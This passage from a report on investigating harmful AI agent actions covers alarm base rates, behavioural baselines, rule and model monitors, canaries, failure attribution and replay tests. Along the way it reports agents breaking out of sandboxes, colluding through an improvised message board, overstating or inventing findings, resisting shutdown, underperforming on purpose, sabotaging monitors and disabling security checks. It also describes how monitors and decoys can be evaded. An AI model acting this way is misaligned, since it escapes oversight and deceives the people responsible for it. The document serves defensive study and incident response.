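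Critics complained mainly about what Anthropic left out. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, and another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a "marketing stunt". According to CyberScoop, Beaumont also thought existing tools could do what the report described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, said in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

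Beaumont's complaint about indicators is the strongest. Hashes of common tools would have helped nobody, but the addresses of the attackers' servers would have let other organisations search their own logs. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities and industry partners. That may have helped those organisations, but nobody else could check Anthropic's account. The public report also does not set out the evidence for blaming a Chinese state group.

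Tentler's doubt is less convincing now. The report does say that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. But by April 2026, AISI had found that two newer models could complete all 32 steps of a simulated network intrusion, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), a team led by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The simulated networks were small and weakly defended.

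Anthropic could see only the part of the campaign that used Claude, and attackers can divide their work among several providers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an attack on Mexican government systems and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, that combined Claude with OpenAI's models. Each provider may then see only innocent-looking requests.

In some attacks, the victim has no AI provider to ask for records. Sysdig (2026) cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models, and says an attacker used exposed models in June to drive an automated hacking tool. The owner of such a server may keep no record of the prompts. Attackers can also send orders through a separate service. Breached.company (2026), a secondary source, describes a case from the research team Unit 42 in which a person used Telegram to give orders to an agent that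 ran on a DeepSeek model. The Telegram messages would be the clearest evidence of human direction, but the victim would have no access to them.

Attacks occasionally leave evidence of a model on the victim's side. In June 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team documented malware called LAMEHUG that requested commands from a language model while running. If an infected machine contacts a model provider it has no reason to use, the victim's network log can record the connection. The victim then knows which provider to ask for the prompts.

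### How long victims waited in 2026

A victim that cannot work out the cause has to wait for the AI's developer to find it and get in touch. The TechRadar op-ed cites three long delays, but they measure different things. OpenAI's own chronology documents the Hugging Face case, which provides a comparison.

| Incident | Interval | Start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 9 days | First breach to OpenAI's warning |
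| Breach in Australia | 84 days | Breach to OpenAI's notification |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | Tip to its detection |
| Gemini's breach of three companies | About four months | Breach to Google's confirmation |

Only the Australian figure is clearly a delay in telling a victim. An Anthropic model sent the false tip on 18 July, so detection 72 days later would have been on about 28 September, and the police may have learned the truth after that. Google might have told the three companies before it confirmed the breach, or some time afterwards. The op-ed is also a secondary source, so these three figures are less certain than the dates for Hugging Face.

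Even so, long waits would not be surprising, because a developer may hold the evidence for months without looking for it, as Anthropic did with the break-ins in its hacking tests. Hugging Face depended only partly on OpenAI, because it had detected the intrusion on its own and kept records that helped confirm the connection.

The op-ed counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and says about half reached an outside party. It advises companies to make themselves easy for AI developers to find, and to write notification terms into their contracts with agent vendors. A contract would not have helped Hugging Face, which was not a customer of the test that attacked it, but a staffed and well-publicised security contact might help any victim. A developer's silence is not evidence of a human attacker until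 the developer has searched its records.

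## How often are the alarms right?

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions and 100 of them are bad, whatever the cause. A detector catches 90% of the bad sessions and flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 bad sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of the 10,089 alarms are right. The same arithmetic applies to any search for rare events. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 1,680 hours, or roughly a month's work for ten people.

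A detector that caught all 100 bad sessions would hardly improve matters, since only 1% of its alarms would be right. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more:

| Harmless sessions flagged | Total alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| 0.009% | 180 | 50% |

For half of its alarms to be right, a detector can flag only about one harmless session in 11,000. Few published detectors come near that. DriftNet, one of the better detectors of hijacked sessions, flagged at least 0.8% of the harmless sessions in its test, or one in 125.

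The result also depends on how common bad sessions are, which a company seldom knows. If 1,000 of the million sessions were bad, 8.3% of the original detector's alarms would be right. But the assumed rate of one in 10,000 may not be too low for office work, since Anthropic found break-ins in only about one in 23,500 runs of its hacking tests.

### What a test score leaves out

Researchers usually test detectors on data where bad sessions are common, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for runs where an agent stopped short of its goal without reporting an error. In one set of runs, 87% had failed, and about 98% of their detector's alarms were right. They calculate that this share would fall to 25% if one run in twenty failed, and to 6% if one in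 a hundred did. They conclude that people should use such a detector to decide which runs to review first, but not as a substitute for the review.

Many studies report a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that AUROC averages over many alarm thresholds that nobody would use. It recommends starting from a false-alarm budget and choosing the threshold t that solves

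maximise R₁(t) subject to R₀(t) ≤ α

Here R₁ is the share of bad cases caught, R₀ is the share of harmless cases flagged, and α is the largest share of harmless cases the company can tolerate flagging. A company that could tolerate 100 false alarms in a million sessions would set α at 0.01%. A detector with an excellent AUROC might catch very few bad cases at that limit.

A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it counts tool calls or whole sessions, because one session can contain dozens of calls. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity to find calls that leak data. A threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls flagged at least one call in 59% of sessions, so stopping every flagged session would have stopped most of the agent's work. The share of flagged sessions would have been about 69% if the flags had been independent,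 but they tended to fall in the same sessions.

### What counts as normal for an agent

A behavioural baseline is a description of an agent's usual actions against which a detector compares new ones. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, build one in four steps:

1. A gateway between the agent and its tools records each call, its result and the order of the calls.
2. Software uses past normal runs to work out which tools must come first and which can swap places. It then cuts the runs into short sequences that recur.
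3. A language model summarises when each sequence makes sense, such as which symptoms should lead to which hospital department.
4. The detector checks whether a new run follows a familiar order and, if it does, whether the run makes sense.

The second check would catch an agent that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even if it called its tools in the usual order.

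Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents for clinic triage and company purchasing. Judging from their published scores, each test contained 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the method caught 96.3% of the clinic anomalies and flagged about 3% of the normal runs. Across both tasks and five language models, the false-alarm rate ranged from about 1% to 36%. Separately, a technology company's testers planted 140 abnormal sequences in the work of a real agent, and the method found 132. This is good evidence that the method works outside a simulation, but it does not show how often the company's ordinary work would raise an alarm.

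A baseline uses past runs to estimate how likely an action is, given its context and the system's hidden properties. Bollinger and colleagues borrow the formula p(v | π, θ) for this probability. The baseline goes out of date when the agent or its work changes. A new model changes the hidden properties, and a new prompt or task changes the context, so either can make a once-rare action normal. For example, if a support agent is newly assigned to issue refunds, its first hundred refunds will all look abnormal.

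Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of mild drift by making an agent's choice of words more random. With the old baseline, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and rebuilding the baseline brought it back to 0.814. Switching the agent to a new model would probably cause a much larger drop.

Detector performance can drop more when the tasks are new. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on recorded agent sessions and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. For a detector that used little more than tool names and the size of each result, AUROC fell from 0.898 on familiar tasks to 0.640 on new ones, because it had partly learned to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks. For a detector that also used the content of each call, AUROC fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

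Rebuilding a baseline can be quick. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's tests, performance barely changed when they cut the number of successful runs from 21 to five. It is harder to be sure that those runs were good. If an attacker is already active, the new baseline may treat the attack as normal. When Naagarajan and Streif mixed in failed runs to make up 30% of the baseline, the score of a detector that compared the agent's text fell from 0.857 to 0.753. A detector that read the model's internal activity was unaffected. The added runs were failed tasks, not attacks, and a patient attacker might shift the baseline more effectively.

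### Fixed rules and learned detectors

A fixed rule flags any step that matches a prewritten pattern, such as a command that grants administrator rights. Rules run quickly and take little compute, and an analyst can see why one fired. They miss anything the rule writers did not anticipate, and they can match harmless text that resembles an attack.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) compared several detectors on 216 coding-agent sessions. In half of them the agent did something harmful outside its task, and each was paired with a harmless session on the same task. A set of 847 rules caught 86.1% of the harmful sessions but also flagged 77.8% of the harmless ones. In the harmful sessions, the rules fired on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong, so many of the apparent successes were false alarms that happened to occur in a harmful session. A second set, which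 enforced 23 kinds of restriction on files, networks and programs, did no better than chance, catching 24.1% of the harmful sessions and flagging 25% of the harmless ones.

Narrower rules can raise far fewer false alarms. In *Parallax* (2026), fixed rules blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. When the system also applied a learned classifier to every type of action, it blocked 18, 14 of them because of the classifier. The classifier was trained on the text of prompt injections and misclassified ordinary actions such as sending an email. However, 50 actions are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate.

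A learned detector finds its own patterns in recorded sessions. Anomaly detection in the strict sense learns only from normal sessions, as Liu and colleagues' method does, and flags whatever does not fit. Zavrak's detectors also learned from labelled attacks, which few companies have. Even so, their results varied greatly with the data. On unfamiliar tasks from one collection of sessions, his best-scoring classifier caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions. On a second collection, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same type of classifier caught 64.3% and flagged 27.4%. Attacks that changed only what the agent sent to a tool, such as a single file path, were especially hard to find, and one of his detectors caught only 37% of them. Zavrak also cites an earlier detector that flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

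These results give some support to the security engineer in the Bollinger study who rated hand-written signatures above automatic anomaly detection. Another expert in the study defended anomaly detection as the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before, but accepted that an advanced AI might blend in with normal activity. The argument about new threats is persuasive for AI agents because they improvise. For example, before OpenAI's agents invented a message board on a package server, nobody would have had a signature for it.

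The options overlap, because people can write rules about behaviour. The security vendor Elastic has mapped the stages of the Hugging Face attack to rules in its products. Some detect when a program that processes datasets suddenly starts a command line or a download tool. Others detect outcomes, such as a process reading stored credentials, contacting an unusual destination or arranging to restart itself later. Rules that detect outcomes do not need to recognise each of the many methods an attacker could use to reach them.

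Elastic recommends quietening alerts about routine steps according to which program started those steps, while keeping the alerts on credentials and outgoing traffic. It contrasts this with trusting a whole tool, which means ignoring everything that an agent or its worker process starts. Exempting Hugging Face's processing service in that way could have hidden the intruders' commands in July, because they ran inside it. Security teams may still be tempted to trust a whole tool because agents set off so many alerts.

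The mapping is a plausible plan, but Elastic sells the rules and chose them after reading public accounts of the attack. Elastic does not claim that they cover everything the agents tried, or agents built to evade them. The engineer is probably right that an unusual session should not wake anyone up by default. Anomaly detection is still useful for deciding which sessions to read and for finding behaviour that needs a new rule.

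### A second model that reads traces

A second language model can read the agent's task and trace and judge whether each step fits the task, using context that a fixed rule ignores. In Felicia and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1-mini caught 95.4% of the harmful sessions and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. In 89% of the harmful sessions it caught, it raised the alarm within three steps of the first harmful action. It was slower to recognise data theft and attempts to gain extra permissions, where the important change can be small. Other models wrote the test sessions, which Felicia and colleagues acknowledge are cleaner than real logs.

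General-purpose models have done far worse elsewhere. *AgentForesight* (2026) asked models to spot a failure in a group of agents while the agents were still working. GPT-4.1 raised false alarms on 85.8% of the safe runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the large general models, on 43.2%. A small model trained for the job raised them on 2.4% but picked out the right step in only 59.5% of the unsafe runs. In Naagarajan and Streif's study, a general model labelled 99% of runs as failures. Success depended on the final contents of a database, which the model could not see. A company can't assume that a good result in one setting will carry over to its own agents, even with a closely related model.

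The largest trial comes from OpenAI. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a model monitored tens of millions of the company's internal coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real session triggered the highest alert level. If there were 20 million sessions, the moderate alert rate was 0.005%, which would be low enough for the opening example. But it is unknown how many cases the monitor missed. OpenAI says it flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees would not have noticed everything either.

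A second model can also miss misconduct that the trace does not reveal, or be misled by text designed to deceive it. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Connor Tabarrok of the safety-testing company Equistamp warns that monitors can become targets as they read logs. The joint federal practices, as National Law Review summarises them, therefore recommend that organisations test their own monitors by attacking them. They also suggest replaying the agent's actions after an incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

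IT Brew also describes a product from JetStream Security that compares agents' reasoning and messages with a blueprint of approved behaviour. A flight-booking agent that tried to order computers would stand out. According to the article, most agents that go wrong are stuck in a loop that wastes money, so even a correct alarm will usually indicate a malfunction.

The table applies some of these measured rates to the opening example, in which one session in 10,000 is bad.

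| Detector | Source | Bad sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | False alarms for each right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 fixed rules | Felicia and colleagues | 86.1% | 77.8% | About 9,000 |
| Classifier trained on attacks, first collection | Zavrak | 92.7% | 7.1% | About 770 |
| Classifier trained on attacks, second collection | Zavrak | 64.3% | 27.4% | About 4,300 |
| Baseline of normal runs, clinic agent | Liu and colleagues | 96.3% | 3.3% | About 350 |
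| Second model | Felicia and colleagues | 95.4% | 5.6% | About 590 |

Only the two detectors from Felicia and colleagues were tested on the same sessions, so the other differences may be due as much to the tests as to the methods.

### Canaries

Canaries avoid much of this problem because they raise an alarm only when a session touches a decoy. Harmless sessions that never touch one cause no false alarms, however many there are or however unusual they look. The federal practices recommend canaries for catching agents that have gone outside their intended boundaries.

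Tracebit, which sells canaries, describes where they might have worked in July. A company could give each container its own decoy credentials. An agent that broke into a container would find them, and trying to use them would reveal which container it had entered. Decoy services on the open internet could also identify an agent that had escaped its sandbox, if it tried credentials that existed only inside the sandbox.

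Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a decoy service that offers to help an attacking agent reach its goal. On the vendor's internal test networks, agents running on a range of models tripped its canaries 100% of the time, but decoys may be easier to find there than in a large, untidy system. In academic work, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* used decoys and other traps to protect all 11 practice machines it tested. *Optional Traps* (2026) asks two questions that matter more to a buyer: whether an agent takes the decoy when a real weakness is also within reach, and whether decoys reduce theft beyond what ordinary security measures achieve.

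Conference slides by odiesec (2026) describe a three-month trial of 50 canaries in email accounts, with no AI agents involved. Three went off, one because of a real incident and two for harmless reasons. One in three is far better than 0.9%, but three alarms are too few to give a reliable rate. In a second trial, the team appears to have switched off the canaries for "invoice" and "wire", presumably to reduce noise, but these were the only two words the intruder searched for.

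Agents may set off more harmless alarms than people do, because an agent asked to summarise a folder will open every file in it, including the decoy. Trying to log in with a decoy password is therefore better evidence than opening the file that contains it.

A canary misses any agent that does harm without touching it. The hijacked accounts agent, for example, went straight to the suppliers' bank details. An attacker may also learn to tell real credentials from false ones. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) studies decoy credentials placed beside real ones in the text an agent reads. The decoys fail if the text shows which credential belongs to a working tool, because the attacker can ask for that one. Even a canary that works may leave little time to respond, and Tracebit (2026) does not expect fast detection alone to be enough as AI attackers improve.

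### Why two detectors may be little better than one

Suppose the company in the opening example adds a second detector with the same rates and investigates only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 81 of the 100 bad sessions and flags about 100 harmless ones, so 45% of the alarms are right. If the second detector makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share of alarms that are right stays at 0.9%.

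Real detectors fall somewhere in between. For example, a database migration may look strange to both an anomaly detector and a second model. If the pair still catches 81 bad sessions but shares one false alarm in ten, it will flag about 1,000 harmless sessions, and 7.5% of its alarms will be right.

The company could instead investigate when either detector raises an alarm. If the detectors' errors are independent, it would catch 99 of the 100 bad sessions but receive nearly 20,000 alarms. That might make sense if each alarm triggers an automatic check that uses almost no resources, but not if a person has to do the checking.

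Detectors can miss the same failures as well as raise the same false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif compared a detector based on a model's internal activity with one based on its text. Both missed 36 of 144 failed runs, compared with about 24 expected if their misses had been independent. Combining the two with a check for tool errors caught 63.2% of failures, against 62.5% for the text detector alone at the same false-alarm setting.

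Combining two detectors can work less well than using the better one alone. Felicia and colleagues let their 847 rules settle the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to the second model, which saves money. This combination caught 75.9% of the harmful sessions and flagged 44.4% of the harmless ones, both worse than the second model alone. The rules often gave wrong results with high confidence, and those cases were never passed to the model.

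Detectors are more likely to make different mistakes if they rely on different evidence. A false explanation in a trace can mislead two models that both read it, whereas an attempt to use a decoy key leaves a record on another system. But a harmless event, such as an authorised security test that uses the decoy key, can still set off both kinds of alarm.

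## How can investigators tell the three causes apart?

A harmful action alone rarely shows whether an outside attacker, a trusted insider or the AI itself caused it. Investigators have a better chance of identifying the cause if they compare several kinds of evidence, then rerun the session with different changes to see which one stops the action.

In the table, a strong sign is much more likely under one cause than under the others, and a weak sign is only somewhat more likely. A shared sign is about as likely under at least one other cause.

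| Evidence | Outside attacker | Trusted insider | AI without instruction | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What came just before | Agent read outside text describing the action (strong) | User asked for the action (strong) | Task was blocked (weak) | Software or a setting changed (weak) |
| Whose goal the action served | A stranger's (shared) | The user's or a new employer's (shared) | The assigned task, by forbidden means (strong) | Nobody's (weak) |
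| Where the data went | Unknown account (shared) | Account tied to the user (strong) | Somewhere useful to the task (weak) | Account with nearly the right name (weak) |
| Which identity was used | Agent's key, with no matching session (strong) | Agent's key, on behalf of the user (shared) | Login nobody issued to the agent (shared) | Agent's usual key (shared) |
| Which other runs show it | Those that read the same text (strong) | Those of one user, or after one person's edit (strong) | Unconnected runs of the same model (strong) | Those with the same setting or version (strong) |
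| What was concealed, and from whom | The theft, from the user (shared) | The request, from the employer (weak) | The forbidden step, from the operator (weak) | Nothing (weak) |

These ratings are judgements based on known cases, because nobody has measured how often each sign occurs under each cause. Comparing with other runs is most useful because each cause spreads differently, whether through a document, a person, a model or a setting. An account with nearly the right name could be a typing error, but attackers also register such names on purpose.

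### Tracing the instruction to its source

Investigators should first find out where the instruction came from. In the repository alert, the best clue is the name of the unknown account, because the agent had to get it from somewhere. Investigators should look for the earliest place the name appears in the trace.

If the name first appears in a stranger's bug report, prompt injection is the likely cause. If it first appears in a user's request, investigators have reason to suspect that user or someone who took over the session. If it first appears in the agent's settings, they need to find out who entered it, and if it first appears in memory, they need to examine the session that stored it. If it first appears in the agent's own reasoning, the agent may have invented it or mistyped a real name, or the harness may have failed to keep the text where the agent found it.

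This search is slow when a trace has hundreds of steps. Researchers are trying to automate a similar search, called failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step in a transcript whose error ultimately caused a wrong final answer. Step accuracy is the probability that a method picks exactly that step. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because the method only has to pick a step taken by the same agent.

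The earliest error may come well before the wrong answer. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. DeFA attributes the failure to step 16. For each suspect step, it uses a language model to assess whether a correct alternative was available and whether taking it would have prevented the failure.

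Accuracy in finding the right step is still low. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a language model that read the whole transcript found the right step in 2 to 4% of failures, while AgentScope, a purpose-built method, found it in 28 to 31%. AgentScope named the right type of error in 42 to 46% of failures, compared with 18 to 21% for the simpler approach. These tests used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, so newer models may do better.

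Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that a model's internal activity only weakly distinguished the steps that caused failures from other steps. Experts can trace failures by hand, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that this is very expensive and that their answers are often inconsistent.

Even an imprecise method can show an investigator where to start reading. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) therefore also reports a score that counts a guess as correct if it falls within a set number of steps of the right one. But these methods are used to find mistakes in failed tasks, and a hijacked agent may complete its task correctly while stealing data. Finding the step where a run went wrong also doesn't show who was responsible.

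An automated tracer can consistently identify the wrong cause. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, planted false entries in a memory shared by three agents, then ran three tracing methods on the records of 64 harmful runs. One method identified the model as the cause every time. Another identified the model in 32 cases and the memory in 32, and the third was inconclusive in all 64. A company that trusted the first method would have retrained the model and left the false entries in place.

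Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that auditing the model cannot distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model, because both can produce identical session logs. The proof matters less to an investigator who can look beyond the logs. In 59 of 65 valid test cases, the agent cited the false memory entry in its reasoning to justify the harmful step. An investigator could have followed that citation and asked who approved the supposed policy.

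### Replaying the session without the suspect content

A suspicious passage did not necessarily cause the action, since agents often read instructions without following them. Investigators can test whether it did by replaying the session with and without the passage. They should run the replays in isolation, with dummy accounts and copies of the tools, so that the agent cannot leak the code again.

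To make the comparison fair, *AgentSentry* (2026) saves the agent's state after a tool returns output but before the agent acts on it. Each replay starts from that point and changes only the user's request or the outside content, so random differences in earlier steps cannot affect the result.

*CausalArmor* (2026) removes one part of the agent's input at a time and measures how much less likely the agent's action becomes. The user's request usually has the most influence in a harmless session, but in a successful prompt injection, a single outside passage has far more. *AttriGuard* (2026) similarly distinguishes actions that the user's task supports from actions that outside content drives. It warns against judging an action only by whether it seems plausible, because an attacker can easily make it seem plausible.

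All three systems are designed to stop injections while an agent is working, but the same comparison can help after an incident. Ahad and colleagues tested a version for investigators:

1. Rerun the agents several times to check that the harm still occurs.
2. Remove the memory entry that the agents retrieve most often, and rerun them.
3. If the harm continues, put the entry back and remove the next one.
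4. Stop when removing an entry ends the harm, and treat that entry as the cause.

This procedure found the planted entry in 21 of the 24 attack scenarios where the harm could be reproduced, and it wrongly flagged no entries in the 14 harmless scenarios. The samples are small, but it did far better than the tracing methods on the same kind of attack. Its main weakness is that it removes only one entry at a time. If two entries can each cause the harm, the harm still happens when either one is removed. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 entries have more than a million combinations.

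### How randomness limits a replay

A model can respond differently to the same input, so one replay proves little. If an agent takes the harmful step with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replays is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the coding agent pushes code to the unknown account in 10% of sessions like this one, investigators who ran ten replays would miss the behaviour about 35% of the time. They would need 29 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

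The comparison also needs enough runs. If the agent pushes the code in 12 of 20 replays with the bug report and in none of 20 without it, the report almost certainly made a difference. Two pushes against none would be much weaker evidence, because even if the report had no effect, both pushes would fall in the group with the report about one time in four.

A replay can differ from the original run for reasons other than randomness in the model's choice of words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists several, including changes to the model version, its settings, the documents it can retrieve and the state of its tools. A provider may also update or withdraw a model without telling customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want providers to offer a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each action to the exact model version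 and configuration behind it.

The agent may also notice that the replay isn't real, as in any staged test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes research in which Google's Gemini often treated test environments as puzzles that called for unconventional solutions, or as simulations without consequences. Comparing replays with and without the passage is still informative, because both share the same artificial setting.

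### Repeating the session with a clean model version

One kind of "clean" version is the same model with an empty memory, the approved instructions and a newly installed harness. If the action stops with this version, the cause was probably in the old memory, instructions or harness.

The second is a trusted set of weights, such as an earlier checkpoint or a fresh copy whose hash matches the developer's. Investigators should keep everything else the same, because removing part of the input might also remove a backdoor's trigger. If the action stops only when they change the weights, someone may have altered the model, although if they used an earlier checkpoint, ordinary training since then could also have introduced the behaviour.

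Few victims can run the second test themselves. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the problem with an invented financial firm whose agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can replay the session with its own documents, and it finds that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own. Only the model's provider can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator who sees only the agent's outputs can't tell a faulty model from a bad input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has evaluated their procedure on a set of real investigations.

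If the action recurs in a clean version with no outside instruction, the model is much more likely to be the cause, though it may just be confused. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the software that monitors it. This looks like sabotage, but the agent could also have misunderstood something or made a mistake, and each explanation needs a different fix. *Model Incrimination* likewise argues that concerning behaviour is not enough to establish misalignment.

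The next step is to remove a possible source of confusion and run the session again. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* did this in a test where models sometimes resisted being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be the main task, though its behavior looked like self-preservation. When the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

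Retesting a model with a clearer instruction does not settle every case. *Why did my model do that?* concluded that confusion about what the user wanted almost entirely explained why DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a test. A commenter disagreed about o3, citing an earlier study that varied more conditions, including the consequences of the model's choice. The objection is reasonable because a rewritten prompt can change several things at once, so an investigator should try more than one rewrite and also vary what the model stands to gain.

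Investigators could rewrite the coding agent's instructions to say that it must never send code to an account outside the company. If the pushes stop, unclear instructions probably contributed to the incident. The original push would still be unacceptable, since a sensible employee would not need to be told, but the company would know that a clearer rule might prevent a repeat.

### Other runs and change records

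Investigators should next look for the same behaviour in four separate groups of sessions: those that read the same bug report, those started by the same user, those with the same settings, and those that share only the model. If the push appears only in sessions that read the bug report, the report is the likely cause. If it appears in sessions that share only the model, the model is the most likely cause.

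A model's tendency to resist shutdown may depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Resistance rates differed substantially between models and changed with the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. Investigators should therefore compare sessions with similar instructions, and should not clear one model because another behaved well.

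Investigators check change records last because the earlier tests show which changes matter. If the push stops when investigators restore the approved settings, they can look for whoever edited those settings. They should still secure the records on the first day, in case someone tries to alter them.

| Test | Result | What it suggests | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the account name | It first appears in a stranger's bug report | Prompt injection | Whether the agent acted on the report |
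| Replay without the report | The pushes stop | The report was a cause | Who wrote it |
| Use a fresh memory and approved settings | The pushes stop | Poisoned memory or a bad setting | Whether anyone meant harm |
| Use trusted weights | The pushes stop | Altered weights or a side effect of training | Who changed the model, and why |
| Clarify the instruction | The pushes stop | Confusion contributed | Why the agent chose that account |
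| Compare other runs | Unconnected teams see the same behaviour | A tendency in the model | Whether the teams share a hidden fault |
| Check change records | An unapproved edit came just before | An insider or a stolen account | Whether an agent made the edit |

An insider could also write the bug report under a false name. The injected text shows how someone steered the agent, but investigators need further evidence to show that this person was an outsider.

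### Working out the odds for the repository alert

Investigators can combine this evidence using Bayes' rule, even when their numbers are rough. For example, before looking at the trace, they might put the chance of an outside attacker at 30%, an insider at 10%, AI misbehaviour at 10% and malfunction at 50%.

They then find that the agent read a page naming the unknown account just before the push. They judge that the chance of finding this would be 0.6 if an outsider were responsible and 0.02 under each other cause. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching likelihood gives:

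- Outside attacker: 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18
- Insider: 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002
- AI: 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002
- Malfunction: 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01

The total is 0.194, so the chance of an outside attacker rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.194, or 93%.

Suppose investigators find no such page, but do find that the agent's task was blocked and that the push recurs in a clean copy. They judge that the probability of these findings together would be 0.02 if an outsider was responsible, 0.05 if an insider was, 0.5 if the AI was and 0.1 if the cause was a malfunction.

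| Cause | At the start | Page names the account | No page, blocked task, recurs in a clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | 30% | 93% | 5% |
| Insider | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| AI | 10% | 1% | 45% |
| Malfunction | 50% | 5% | 45% |

In the second case, AI misbehaviour and malfunction are equally likely, because the evidence is five times as likely under misbehaviour but malfunction was five times as likely to begin with. If the agent had written in its reasoning that the account did not belong to the company and pushed the code anyway, investigators might consider that eight times as likely under misbehaviour as under malfunction. The odds would then be 8 to 1 in favour of misbehaviour.

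All these numbers are invented, and other starting chances would give different results. If the starting chance of an outside attacker were only 5%, and that of malfunction 75%, finding the page would still raise the chance of an outside attacker to 61%. The second result depends more on the starting chances. If AI misbehaviour started at 2% and malfunction at 58%, the same evidence would raise misbehaviour to only 13% and malfunction to 73%. A company with little experience of its agents should be especially cautious about reaching the second kind of conclusion.

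Investigators must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. The findings in the example are connected, because an agent that meets a block is more likely to repeat the push in a replay that includes the same block. The example therefore gives one likelihood for the whole set of findings.

### When more than one cause is at work

A real incident may fit more than one column of the table. A prompt injection can succeed because the model already had a tendency to do what the injected text suggests. Suppose the coding agent pushes code only when it reads the hostile bug report, while another model reads the same report and ignores it. Removing the report or fixing the agent's weakness would each have prevented the incident, so both were causes.

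Sometimes each cause is enough to produce the harm on its own. In three of the scenarios that Ahad and colleagues tested, the harm continued after they removed the false memory entry. The model kept adding patient identifiers to its reports, apparently because earlier reports contained so much clinical vocabulary. Deleting the false entry was still the right thing to do.

Agents can also persuade one another, as they did on the July message board. Investigators then have to trace the messages back to the first one and find out why its author wrote it. The chain began with an outside attack if that agent had read an attacker's text, and with misbehaviour if it was trying to get round a blocked task. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that harm can also come from the interaction of components that each work as expected, in which case there may be no single faulty agent to find.

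The cause is harder to judge when an agent uses forbidden means to carry out a vague human order. A manager might tell an agent to get the release out tonight "whatever it takes", and the agent might choose to turn off a security check to do it. If the agent also turns off the check after a normally worded request, the manager's wording probably mattered little. If it leaves the check on, the wording contributed, though that doesn't show that the manager wanted the check turned off.

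An insider may also blame the AI. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the randomness of AI systems can provide "plausible deniability". The developer in the earlier example could claim to have asked for an ordinary backup and not known where the agent would put it. Investigators can compare this account with the original request, including any copy held by the model provider. They can also replay the session with only the backup request. If the agent never chooses the outside account in 50 attempts, the developer's story is less credible but still possible.

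If the agent breaks the rules again in a replay, the developer could still be responsible. Someone who knows that an agent breaks rules when blocked could create the block on purpose. The replay would show a real tendency in the model, but only the change records might show who created the block. An employee who blames the AI may also be telling the truth, so investigators should test that claim as they would any other explanation.

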